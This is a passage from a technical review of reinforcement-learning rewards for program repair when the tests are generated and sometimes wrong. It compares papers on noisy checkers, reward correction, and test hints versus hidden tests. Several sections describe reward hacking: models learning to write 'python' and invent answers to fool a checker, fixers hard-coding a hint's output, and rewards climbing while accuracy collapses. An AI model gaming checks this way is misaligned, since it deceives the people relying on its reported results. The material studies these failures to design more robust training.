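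Their database experiment is closer to program repair. In BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries, the reward depends on whether the model's query returns the same result as the stored one, so a faulty stored query works much like a test with a wrong expected output. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. People made these errors, so the errors had no special tendency to match the models' mistakes, but they still lowered scores. However, the 62% error rate was well above the 24% to 29% that Tang and colleagues measured for their generated tests.

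### Mistakes that pay on many tasks

A wrong expected answer can train a model to get one problem wrong, but a single habit that earns the reward on every problem can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they knew every right answer and could build any fault into the checker. One faulty checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and another accepted any that contained "Certainly". The table gives the accuracy of two models on 500 new sums after training.

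| Checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
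| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage even at a 50% error rate, and the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. Predictable false positives did much more damage, though how much varied. The models simply began their ordinary, mostly correct reasoning with the word "Certainly", but with "python" they started to write code that nobody ran and invent a result.

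Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. When they trained models with a range of three-word triggers, common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, rare triggers with a negative value faded away, and triggers with a positive value led to a plateau. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of the model's early answers and the second in 5.9%. Training ended at 2% accuracy with the first and 89% with the second.

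A program that returns a generated test's wrong expected output is itself wrong, so a perfect checker would give it a negative advantage whenever its group contains a correct program. Wrong expected outputs are therefore more like "python" than "Certainly", and a lot depends on how often the fixer makes the matching mistake to begin with.

The comparison is limited because "python" worked on every sum, while an expected output of 4.0 applies to a single street. To cause a similar collapse, the test writer would have to make the same kind of mistake across many problems, such as always leaving out an end point or rounding down, and that mistake would have to earn reward more reliably than correct code. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. When it accepted "python" 80% of the time, training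 was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

If a mistake affects a quarter of all tests and is spread evenly across problems, programs that reproduce it would probably earn less reward than correct ones. They could still earn more on a recognisable type of problem where the test writer is usually wrong. An audit that reports only an overall validity rate would miss this, so it makes sense to break the rate down by type of problem and type of mistake.

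A checker with a lower initial error rate can even produce worse models. The checker that accepted approximate answers allowed a range of errors on both sides of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues halved this range by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed all their errors in one direction.

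False negatives were easier to escape in these experiments. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A fixer can't get around an invalid test this way, because every correct program fails it. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects everything in some area, training there can at best plateau.

### Why the conclusions differ

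Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by comparing the kinds of error. Training tolerated wrong labels when they came from random flips, but was damaged when they followed the model's own mistakes. They conclude that the structure of the errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how severe each outcome is.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was only 70.4%, and the score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge had only one run and the cause is uncertain, but the tolerance for random errors did not extend to every imperfect checker.

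Gupta and Joshi class Zhu and Kang's wrong answers as errors that a model can't exploit, because they are tied to particular questions and the model can't learn a general trick from them. They expect such errors to lower accuracy gradually rather than cause a collapse. This is probably the best guess for generated tests with unrelated mistakes. It is less safe when the test writer keeps making the same mistake, and nobody in these studies trained a fixer on generated tests while varying how often mistakes repeat.

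The kind of error doesn't fully determine how training goes. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped. J was 0.4, so the model should only have learned more slowly, as a Qwen model did even with 40% flipped. A positive J is necessary but doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

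If the error rates are known, it seems natural to adjust the reward for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, had in mind cases such as a checker that rejects 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. The "backward" correction of Cai and colleagues simply inverts the formula for the expected reward:

corrected reward = (r − FP) / J

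Since the expected value of r is FP + J × r*, the expected value of the corrected reward is r*, the reward that the program deserves. With FP = 0.4625 and J = 0.2875, the two possible rewards become

- pass: (1 − 0.4625) / 0.2875 ≈ 1.87
- fail: (0 − 0.4625) / 0.2875 ≈ −1.61

The correction works on average. A correct program passes 75% of the time, so its average reward is 0.75 × 1.87 − 0.25 × 1.61 = 1. A wrong program passes 46.25% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4625 × 1.87 − 0.5375 × 1.61 = 0.

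The correction increases the variance of the reward by a factor of 1/J², here about 12, because the corrected rewards are 1/J (about 3.5) apart instead of one unit apart. The corrected reward of a correct program has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a single result provides very little information. Halving J would quadruple the variance factor. Near J = 0, the correction is useless, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates also have large effects.

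The correction also has to come after GRPO's normalisation. A correction made earlier would cancel out, because subtracting the same number from every reward in a group and dividing by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Dividing by J after normalisation mainly changes the size of the update. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as, in effect, a change in learning rate.

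Cai and colleagues also propose a "forward" correction that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a small model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. The forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in an experiment where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, similarly treat errors as random flips, estimate how often they occur, and correct the update. Gupta and Joshi put their best gain on mathematics at 6.7 points.

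These methods did not help when labels were actually wrong. When Zhu and Kang made half of the training answers wrong, the forward correction did no better overall than ordinary GRPO, even though they gave it the true error rates, which a designer would not normally have. Models trained with forward correction on the uncorrected database examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected examples.

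In the group of eight, for example, backward correction gives 1.87 to the program that returns the wrong output and −1.61 to the three correct ones, so the wrong program still gets the higher reward. Over many tasks, the corrected rewards average to the right values. But on any one task, a correct program always gets 1.87 if the test is valid and −1.61 if it is invalid, so repeating an invalid test doesn't bring the program's average reward any closer to 1.

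Correcting the reward for this task would require the error rates of this particular test. For an invalid test, FN is 1, FP is b and J is −b. With b = 0.05, the corrected reward would be −19 for a pass and +1 for a fail, which favours the correct programs. But anyone who knew those rates would already know that the test was wrong and could discard it.

Egashira and colleagues had more success when they added some correct rewards. Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten largely turned the plateaus into delays. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger word, because they could combine it with correct arithmetic and satisfy both checkers. A fixer can't satisfy both a correct expected output and a wrong one for the same input, because its program returns only one value.

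## Showing the test as a hint and scoring on hidden tests

Designers can do without these corrections if they use the generated test only as a hint and compute the reward from hidden tests.

### Public tests for feedback, private tests for reward

Researchers first separated feedback from reward for a reason other than incorrect tests. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) trained Llama models to solve CodeContests problems in up to three attempts. After each attempt, software ran the program on the problem's public tests (usually there was only one). If the program gave a wrong answer, the next prompt showed the input, the expected output and the program's output. Once the program passed the public tests or the attempts ran out, the software also ran it on private tests that the model never saw. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every public and private test and −1 if it failed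 any, with a small penalty for replies that contained no valid code.

Without the private tests, the model could have earned the full reward by copying the expected output from the feedback into its next program. Gehring and colleagues also mention that a small public set is quick to run after each attempt.

Training raised the share of test problems solved within three attempts from 10.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the researchers withheld the public test results during training, the smaller model reached only 10.9%, so most of its gain depended on the feedback. (They also gave the trained models feedback from unrelated problems, an experiment that a later section describes.)

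*MURPHY* (2025) extends GRPO to several rounds of repair and, during training, uses a single test suite per problem for both the error messages and the reward. Its models still beat earlier methods on hidden tests by up to 6 percentage points, so the opportunity to copy doesn't always ruin training.

Both projects treat every test as correct, so Gehring and colleagues could safely count the public tests towards the reward. Generated tests give a designer a stronger reason to separate the visible tests from the scoring tests, because even an honest attempt to satisfy a wrong visible test can produce a wrong program.

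### FixAudit's four training stages

Tang and colleagues' system, published in April 2026 under the name FixAudit, applies the split to tests that may be wrong. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 6,981 problems from TACO, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and kept only problems with at least 20 tests. Training has four stages:

- Stage A uses ordinary supervised training. The model learns to predict what a given program returns on an input, and to work out the correct output from the problem description alone. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the examples, and the researchers kept about 32,000 with correct answers.
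- Stage B trains the fixer with reinforcement learning. The fixer sees the problem, a faulty program and a public test that the program fails. It earns 1 if the repaired program passes that test and causes no regression, and 0 otherwise.
- Stage C trains the test writer to read a repaired program and write a test that exposes a remaining bug. Its reward, which a later section covers, requires a correct expected output.
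- Stage D trains the fixer again, this time on tests from the test writer.

Each reinforcement learning stage ran for 100 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates advantages the same way but allows larger increases than decreases in an answer's probability.

In Stage B, Tang and colleagues can safely require the fixer to pass the visible test because it is a trusted public test. They drop this requirement in Stage D, where the test writer supplies the visible test.

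### The reward in the last stage

Let Δ be the number of hidden tests that the program failed before the repair and passes after it. The Stage D reward is

- 0, if the repair breaks any test that the program passed before;
- min(1, 0.1 × Δ) + (1 if the repaired program passes every hidden test), otherwise.

Each newly passed hidden test earns 0.1, up to a total of 1, and a program that passes all the hidden tests earns a bonus of 1, for a maximum of 2. The check for regressions covers both public and hidden tests. The formula doesn't include the generated test.

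Tang and colleagues illustrate the process with a problem that gives an integer X and a list of excluded integers. The program must return the integer closest to X that isn't on the list, choosing the smaller one in a tie. A first repair had taken the program from 10 to 13 of the 15 hidden tests, but it still accepted only positive answers. The test writer noticed this and wrote a test with X = 1 and the number 1 excluded. The expected output was 0, and the program returned 2. The fixer changed the condition "c > 0" to "c >= 0", and the program then passed all 15 tests. Under the formula, this repair earns

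min(1, 0.1 × 2) + 1 = 1.2.

The same example shows how much the reward relies on the hidden tests. The repaired program still rejects negative answers, so if X is 1 and the list contains 0, 1 and 2, it returns 3 instead of the correct answer, −1. The program is fully correct only if the problem's input limits require X and every excluded number to be positive, because 0 is then always available and closer to X than any negative number.

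The algorithm compares repairs within a group, so the advantage of a partial repair depends on the other repairs. Suppose that in a group of eight repairs of the 13-out-of-15 program, two pass all 15 tests, one passes 14 and five gain nothing. Their rewards are 1.2, 0.1 and 0, which give advantages of about +1.73, −0.41 and −0.61. Training discourages the partial repair, though less than the ones that gain nothing. If the two complete repairs had also gained nothing, the partial repair would have had the only nonzero reward and an advantage of about +2.65. So on hard problems, passing one more hidden test can have a large effect on training.

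The next table shows the formula's results for right and wrong hints. "Matching the hint" means changing the program so it returns the expected output.

| Program before the repair | Hint | Reward for leaving the program alone | Reward for matching the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some hidden tests | Right, and reveals a bug | 0 | Up to 2 (1.2 in the example) |
| Fails some hidden tests | Wrong | 0 | Usually 0, more if the change happens to fix something |
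| Passes all hidden tests | Right | 1 | 1 (a correct program already matches) |
| Passes all hidden tests | Wrong | 1 | 0 if the change breaks a test, otherwise 1 |

The fixer earns 0 if it leaves a faulty program alone, and a bad repair can't earn less, even if it breaks ten tests. The fixer does miss the reward for a proper repair, and it gets a negative advantage if other repairs in the group do better. But following a wrong hint can lose the fixer a bonus only when the program already passes every hidden test.

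### Why a wrong hint does not bias the objective

Write s for the problem and the current program, h for the hint, and R(s, y) for the reward of a repaired program y. Training tries to find a policy π, a rule for choosing repairs, that maximises

V(π) = the average of R(s, y), where π chooses y after reading s and h.

The hint can change which repair the fixer chooses, but it doesn't affect the score a given repair receives. The fixer can ignore the hint and choose a repair from s alone, in which case its score is the same whether the hints are perfect, random or deliberately misleading. The best policy that can use hints therefore scores at least as well as the best policy that can't.

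This argument fails if the reward depends on passing the generated test. The same correct repair would then get a higher reward when the hint is right than when it is wrong, and ignoring a wrong hint would no longer keep it from lowering the fixer's reward.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make the same observation about written criticism of a model's answers. The objective remains well defined if meaningless text replaces the criticism, and the model "might simply learn to ignore it". They consider this a weakness because they want models to learn from the criticism and give better first answers without it. But being able to ignore the text is a safeguard for a fixer that reads unreliable tests.

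Decision theorists proved a general version of this result long before language models. In 1967, I. J. Good showed that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and describes a closely related argument that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. The main step is the inequality

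Σₕ maxₐ f(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ f(a, h),

where f(a, h) is the probability of seeing evidence h multiplied by the expected utility of action a once h is known. On the left, the person chooses the best action for each piece of evidence. On the right, the person must choose one action for all of them. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Suppose a generated test contradicts the program, and the fixer can either match the test or leave the program alone. For simplicity, assume that matching a correct test completes the repair and earns 1.2, and that a program contradicted by a wrong test was already correct. The table gives a rough estimate of the average reward, using the earlier audit's lower bounds for the share of contradicting tests that are correct, which are 35% for APPS and 52% for CodeContests.

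| Policy | 35% of tests right | 52% of tests right |
|---|---|---|
| Always match the test | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Always leave the program alone | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Match the test only when it is right | 1.07 | 1.10 |

A fixer that can't tell right tests from wrong ones should match the tests only if more than about 45% of them are right. By Good's theorem, the best policy scores at least the larger of the first two figures in each column. Any gain beyond that depends on telling right tests from wrong ones, for instance by working out the answer from the problem description.

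The assumption about wrong tests is generous, because many of the programs that wrong tests contradict have bugs elsewhere. If only half of those programs passed all the hidden tests, leaving them alone would earn 0.33 in the first column, less than the 0.42 for always matching. Under this reward, a fixer may do best by following every hint, even when most hints that contradict its program are wrong. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a fixer judges its hints well.

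### When the argument fails

Good's theorem assumes a person who already knows how reliable the evidence is and always makes the best choice. A fixer has to learn both from a limited number of examples. In FixAudit, the fixer also enters Stage D after 100 steps of Stage B, where it got no reward unless it passed the test it was shown. It probably starts Stage D with a habit of following the tests it sees, and it has another 100 steps to learn when to ignore them.

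The danger to correct programs is real. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to repair programs that always contained a bug, and rewarded them only for passing the tests. They then asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct.

| Model | Correct programs left untouched, before and after training | Correct programs broken, before and after training |
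|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

All three models became more likely to edit correct code, though they broke it slightly less often. The training objective gave them no incentive to leave correct programs alone, because they were never trained on one. FixAudit's formula does give that incentive, since a correct program loses its bonus if the fixer breaks it. But this matters only if enough of the programs in Stage D are already correct, and Tang and colleagues don't report how many were. The formula also doesn't penalize unnecessary but harmless edits.

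Zhan and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for repairs that change only the faulty lines. The 4-billion-parameter model then left 48.0% of correct programs untouched and broke 13.5%, while repairing about as many faulty programs as before. A designer could add a similar term to a hint-based reward, because it depends on trusted tests and a known correct repair rather than the hint. The term requires a record of which lines were faulty, which is easy to get when researchers insert the bugs themselves.

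A fixer that has learned to use hints can also do worse if their quality changes. In the example above, a fixer trained where 52% of contradicting tests are right would learn to match them. If only 35% were right in later use, it would earn 0.42, while leaving the program alone would earn 0.65. The share can fall even if the test writer stays the same, because a contradicting test is less likely to be right as the program improves from one round of repair to the next.

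The argument applies to the score on the hidden tests, which is not quite the same as correctness. If the hidden tests for the lantern problem miss its bug, the flawed program earns 1 without any change, so a correct hint that exposes the bug doesn't raise the reward. Following a wrong hint doesn't lower the reward either, as long as no hidden test covers the resulting error. The fixer could even add a special case that returns the hint's expected output for that exact input, and it would lose reward only if the hidden tests included that input.

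### A stronger guarantee for a simpler problem

*Online Learning with Imperfect Hints* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that covers the learning process itself. In each of T rounds, a player receives a hint vector h and then picks a point x within distance 1 of the origin. The player then learns a cost vector c and suffers a loss equal to the inner product ⟨c, x⟩. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the single point that would have done best if picked every round.

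Without hints, the best possible regret grows in proportion to √T. If every hint points at least slightly in the direction of the cost, regret can grow as slowly as log T. Bhaskara and colleagues call a hint good if ⟨c, h⟩ ≥ α‖c‖² for some positive number α, and bad otherwise. With B bad hints, the regret of their algorithm is at most of the order

((1 + √B) / α) × log(1 + T − B),

and it never exceeds the order of √T, however bad the hints are. Nobody has to tell the algorithm which hints are bad. It first picks a point without using the hint, then moves it in the direction that the hint suggests will reduce the loss. Each time a hint turns out to have pointed the wrong way, the algorithm makes its later moves smaller.

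This guarantee is stronger than the one for the fixer, which applies only to the best possible policy, and training may never reach that policy. This one applies to the decisions the algorithm actually makes, including the early ones, and holds for any sequence of hints.

However, the proof relies on a simple kind of loss, and on the player learning the true loss after every decision. Hidden tests provide similar information during training. After training, a fixer working on a new program usually can't find out whether the last hint was right, so it can't reduce its trust in hints in the same way.

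The formula also suggests that many bad hints can cancel the benefit of good ones. If a quarter of the hints are bad, √B grows as fast as √T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for a player without hints, so the player is still safe but may gain nothing. The comparison with generated tests is loose, because a test with a wrong expected output, such as 4.0 in the lantern test, can still be a good hint.

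### Forcing the fixer to pass the generated test

Tang and colleagues tested the hint design by training a variant of FixAudit that required the Stage D fixer to pass the generated test. The table compares this variant with the full system, a version that has only Stage B reinforcement learning, and other methods. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the submitted program passes every private test.

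| System | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval | LiveCodeBench | Average Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B model | 19.67% | 5.45% | 10.67% | 17.86% | 13.41% |
| Untrained 32B model | 35.70% | 11.00% | 26.30% | 27.68% | 25.17% |
| CURE | 37.30% | 11.90% | 18.30% | 25.00% | 23.13% |
| Specine | 37.70% | 10.30% | 18.70% | 30.36% | 24.34% |
| FixAudit, Stage B only | 34.00% | 17.00% | 21.00% | 33.04% | 26.26% |
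| FixAudit, generated test forced | 42.20% | 26.30% | 23.65% | 32.14% | 31.07% |
| FixAudit, generated test as hint | 46.67% | 30.91% | 28.00% | 33.04% | 34.66% |

CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests, then submits the program that passes the most generated tests. Specine rewrites the problem statement after a failure and starts a new program. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter model as FixAudit, and all three systems could call it up to 20 times per problem. The untrained models wrote their programs directly from the problem description, so their scores do not reflect an equal amount of computation. FixAudit also uses generated tests to help choose its final submission, which a later section discusses.

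Forcing the fixer to pass the generated test lowered the average by 3.6 points. The loss was between 4.3 and 4.7 points on APPS, CodeContests and xCodeEval, but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench scores are all consistent with a set of 112 problems, so the difference would be one problem, 37 solved against 36. The version with only Stage B also solved 37, so the rest of the training did not increase the number of complete solutions, though it raised the average share of private tests passed from 65.1% to 66.9%.

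The four benchmarks then have 877 problems in total, and the hint version solved about 35 more of them than the forced version, a gap of about 4 percentage points. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be a little over 4 points either way. The real margin is probably smaller, because both versions attempted the same problems.

A more serious gap is that Tang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the paper doesn't show how much the scores would change if they trained each version again. Some scores don't correspond to a whole number of problems, so they might be averages, but the paper doesn't describe any averaging. By comparison, *MURPHY* gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

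Tang and colleagues say only that the fixer in the forced version had to pass the generated test, so the exact reward is also unclear. If this condition was added to the usual formula, every correct repair earned 0 whenever the test was invalid. With error rates like those in the audit, about a quarter of the tests would be invalid. If the generated test replaced the hidden tests, the fixer could also have been rewarded for wrong programs.

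Even the forced version scored 4.8 points higher on average than Stage B alone, so imperfect generated tests were still useful when the fixer had to follow them. Part of this gain probably comes from using the tests to choose the final program. When the researchers removed the generated tests from that step but kept the full training, the average fell from 34.66% to 32.24%.

The experiment supports keeping generated outputs out of the reward, but it doesn't show that the fixer learned to judge hints. The hint version may have done better only because its reward was more accurate. A fixer that ignored every hint would also benefit if training stopped penalising its correct repairs. The integer problem doesn't show whether the fixer can recognise a wrong hint, because the hint in that example was right.

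To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the Stage D reward and change only what the fixer sees. One version could receive no test, another a test from a different problem, and another the input without the expected output. They could also count how often the trained fixer follows right and wrong hints. The published ablations include none of these comparisons, and all use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with the full method, which raised its average from 4.55% to 11.20%, but they didn't repeat the forced-test comparison on it. A larger fixer might be better at recognising a wrong expected output, and might then gain more from treating the test as a hint, but they leave larger models to future work.

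## Letting generated labels carry part of the reward

Some tasks have no hidden tests to use for rewarding a fixer. A designer can leave these tasks out of training, or let generated expected outputs decide some of the reward and accept that those outputs will sometimes be wrong. Leaving the tasks out is safer, but it limits training to problems that somebody has already checked.

When a task has trusted tests, a generated label adds little to the reward. It can catch wrong programs that the trusted tests miss, but it denies reward to correct programs whenever its expected output is wrong. The case for generated labels is strongest when only some of the tasks have trusted tests.

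### A generated test that can withhold the reward

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) combined a generated test with a trusted suite. The system repairs real bugs in open-source projects, with separate agents for writing tests and fixing bugs. Both agents are built on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

The researchers separated the two because an agent that writes both the repair and the test can make the same mistake twice. Their example is a bug that occurs only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the function for other lists, test it on other lists, and conclude the bug is gone.

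In ExecCritic, the test writer sees the bug report and the buggy code but none of the fixer's work. It writes a test and the exact command that runs it. Software runs the test on the buggy code and accepts it only if it fails without an error in the test itself. The test writer has five attempts, and the software freezes the first accepted test. The fixer sees the results and can revise its program up to five times, but it can't edit the test. Once the program passes, the software submits it. The fixer may submit a program that still fails if it judges that the test is wrong.

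A clean failure on the buggy code doesn't prove that the expected output is right. The lantern test with the wrong output 4.0 would pass this check too.

In the main training runs, the frozen test was a trusted one from the task's official suite. The reward depended on the fixer's final program:

| Final program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid, for example because the fixer changed a test | 0 |
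| Fails the frozen test | 0.1 |
| Passes the frozen test but fails the official suite | 0.2 |
| Passes both, after at least one revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both on the first attempt | 1.5 |

Any program that passes the official suite also passes a frozen test taken from it. But a generated frozen test may have a wrong expected output, so a program that passes the official suite can fail it and earn only 0.1, while an incorrect program that produces the wrong output earns 0.2.

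GRPO's normalisation enlarges the 0.1 difference in reward. Suppose the frozen test is wrong and the fixer writes eight repairs, three of them correct. One wrong repair passes the test and gets 0.2, and the other seven get 0.1. The standard deviation is only 0.033, so the repair that passes has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. Tao and colleagues trained only on groups whose rewards differed, so they would have kept a group like this. To give a generated label a small influence, a designer has to shrink its effect after normalisation or drop groups in which only that label makes the rewards differ.

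The researchers also trained a fixer with the same reward rule but used generated tests as the frozen tests. They evaluated both fixers on SWE-bench Verified and gave both the same generated tests as feedback.

| Frozen test during training | Solved on the first attempt | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 67.6% | 70.9% |
| Trusted | 68.3% | 72.6% |

The untrained fixer solved 61.2% on the first attempt, so training with generated tests kept most of the improvement. The gap after revision is eight or nine of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The figures are averages of three evaluation runs, which don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

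The gap was small partly because the official suite determined the large rewards in both cases. A wrong generated test could lower a correct program's reward by 1.0 or 1.5, but it could never raise a wrong program's reward by that much. The experiment therefore mainly measured the harm from false negatives, and it provides little evidence about training on tasks without trusted tests.

The gap is also large compared with the total benefit of training with test feedback. A fixer given ordinary repair training, without test feedback, reached 70.3% after revision in the same evaluation. Training with trusted tests raised that by 2.3 points, while training with generated tests raised it by only 0.6. Since the official suite was available for every training task, a designer could instead give the full reward to any program that passes it and use the generated test only as a hint. It would have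 been useful to include that design as a third condition in the comparison.

### Tests from a trained writer as the whole reward

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CURE, makes the best case for using generated tests directly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with CURE for 50 steps, wrote the tests that supplied the reward for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during its 150 steps of training.

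The researchers compared this run with one that used trusted tests. They describe the improvements as comparable on all three of their measures: the accuracy of single programs, the accuracy of the tests the model wrote, and the accuracy of the best program chosen from 16 using 16 generated tests.

CURE had raised the 4-billion-parameter test writer's accuracy from 43.6% to 72.2% on CodeContests, from 50.9% to 86.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 54.1% to 65.8% on Codeforces problems, but the model still got many tests wrong. Its CodeContests accuracy is close to the 70.8% validity that Tang and colleagues measured for their test writer, whose tests did harm when the fixer had to pass them.

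Part of the explanation may be the way CURE combines tests. It scores a program by the number of tests it passes, so one wrong test doesn't cost a correct program the whole reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that if the tests are independent and the signal factor J of a single test is positive, the chance that a correct program passes more of m tests than a wrong one is at least roughly

1 − e^(−J²m/8).

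The bound is loose, but it approaches 1 as m grows. In the earlier example with J = 0.2875, a direct calculation for 16 tests gives about 99%. If the reward required passing all 16 tests, a correct program would earn it only about 1% of the time, because 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 0.01.

The weak point is the assumption that errors in the expected outputs are independent. A test writer that has misread a problem may get all 16 expected outputs wrong in the same way. J is then negative for that problem, and adding tests only makes it more certain that wrong programs earn more reward than correct ones.

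The method also needs trusted data at an earlier stage. CURE doesn't need reference solutions, but it judges the test writer against programs that pass trusted tests, and its training set had about 4,500 CodeContests problems with such tests. The result suggests that a designer can use trusted tests once to train a test writer, then reuse that writer. But it comes from one pair of models and a short run, so a fixer might still learn to exploit patterns in the writer's tests over a longer one.

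### Majority votes as labels

A model can also label problems without any trusted data. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model writes many answers to a question, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns the reward. For program repair, the equivalent would be to run many candidate programs on an input and take their most common output as the expected output.

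At first, these rewards are more accurate than the labels. Gupta and Joshi report that in the original TTRL experiments, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model writes 64 answers to a hard question. Five share the same wrong answer, which becomes the label, two are correct, and the other 57 are wrong in various ways. Those 57 don't match the label, so they correctly get no reward, and 89% of the rewards are right.

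That figure is misleading, however, because all the rewarded answers are wrong and both correct answers go unrewarded. The false-positive rate is 5/62 and the false-negative rate is 1, so J is about −0.08 for this question. Training makes the shared mistake more common, so it wins the next vote more easily.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards based on majority votes and on a model's confidence. Its theoretical analysis finds that all these methods strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when the answers it already favours tend to be right. In the experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Gupta and Joshi report that even the most stable settings collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote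 run, the accuracy of the rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

He et al. found an exception for small datasets, where training avoided collapse even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. They consider majority votes safe for adapting a model to a small set of test questions, but not for large-scale training.

They also distinguish these rewards from external ones, which depend on something other than the model's own beliefs. In early experiments, a model that verified its own answers on problems that are easier to check than to solve improved steadily without the collapse. Generated tests fall between the two kinds of reward. Running a program produces a real output, but the expected output is still a model's belief. If the same model writes both the tests and the fixes, the reward may have much the same weakness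 as a majority vote.

### Trusted labels for a fifth of the problems

If trusted labels are expensive, it makes sense to buy them where they matter most. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that wrong majority labels were the main cause of collapse in their mathematics experiments. When they removed the problems with wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable.

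They then measured how much harm each wrong label does. Their corrective advantage gap is the distance between two lists of advantages for the same group of answers:

gap = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i under the true label and Ãᵢ its advantage under the doubtful one. A correct label has a gap of zero. For a group of eight repairs with three correct, a wrong expected output that no repair returns has a gap of 2.83, because it removes the signal. If one repair returns the wrong output, the gap is 4.55. If all five wrong repairs return it, the gap is 5.66, the largest possible value.

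In the simplest case that Wang, Lu and colleagues analyse, the cosine between the true update and the mistaken one is 1 − gap²/(2G) for a group of G answers. It ranges from 1, when the updates point the same way, to −1, when they are opposite. The last two gaps give cosines of −0.29 and −1, so training on either label moves the model in a harmful direction.

Calculating the gap requires the true label, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. After the model answers a batch of questions, a small classifier estimates how likely each majority label is to be right, using signals such as the distribution and length of the answers. CARE trains on the majority labels rated most reliable, giving less weight to the less reliable ones among them. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining questions. CARE buys trusted labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and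 drops the rest. It also uses the purchased labels to train the classifiers.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Trusted for a random 20%, majority votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
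| Trusted for the 20% with the largest true gaps, majority votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with 20% trusted | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Trusted for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

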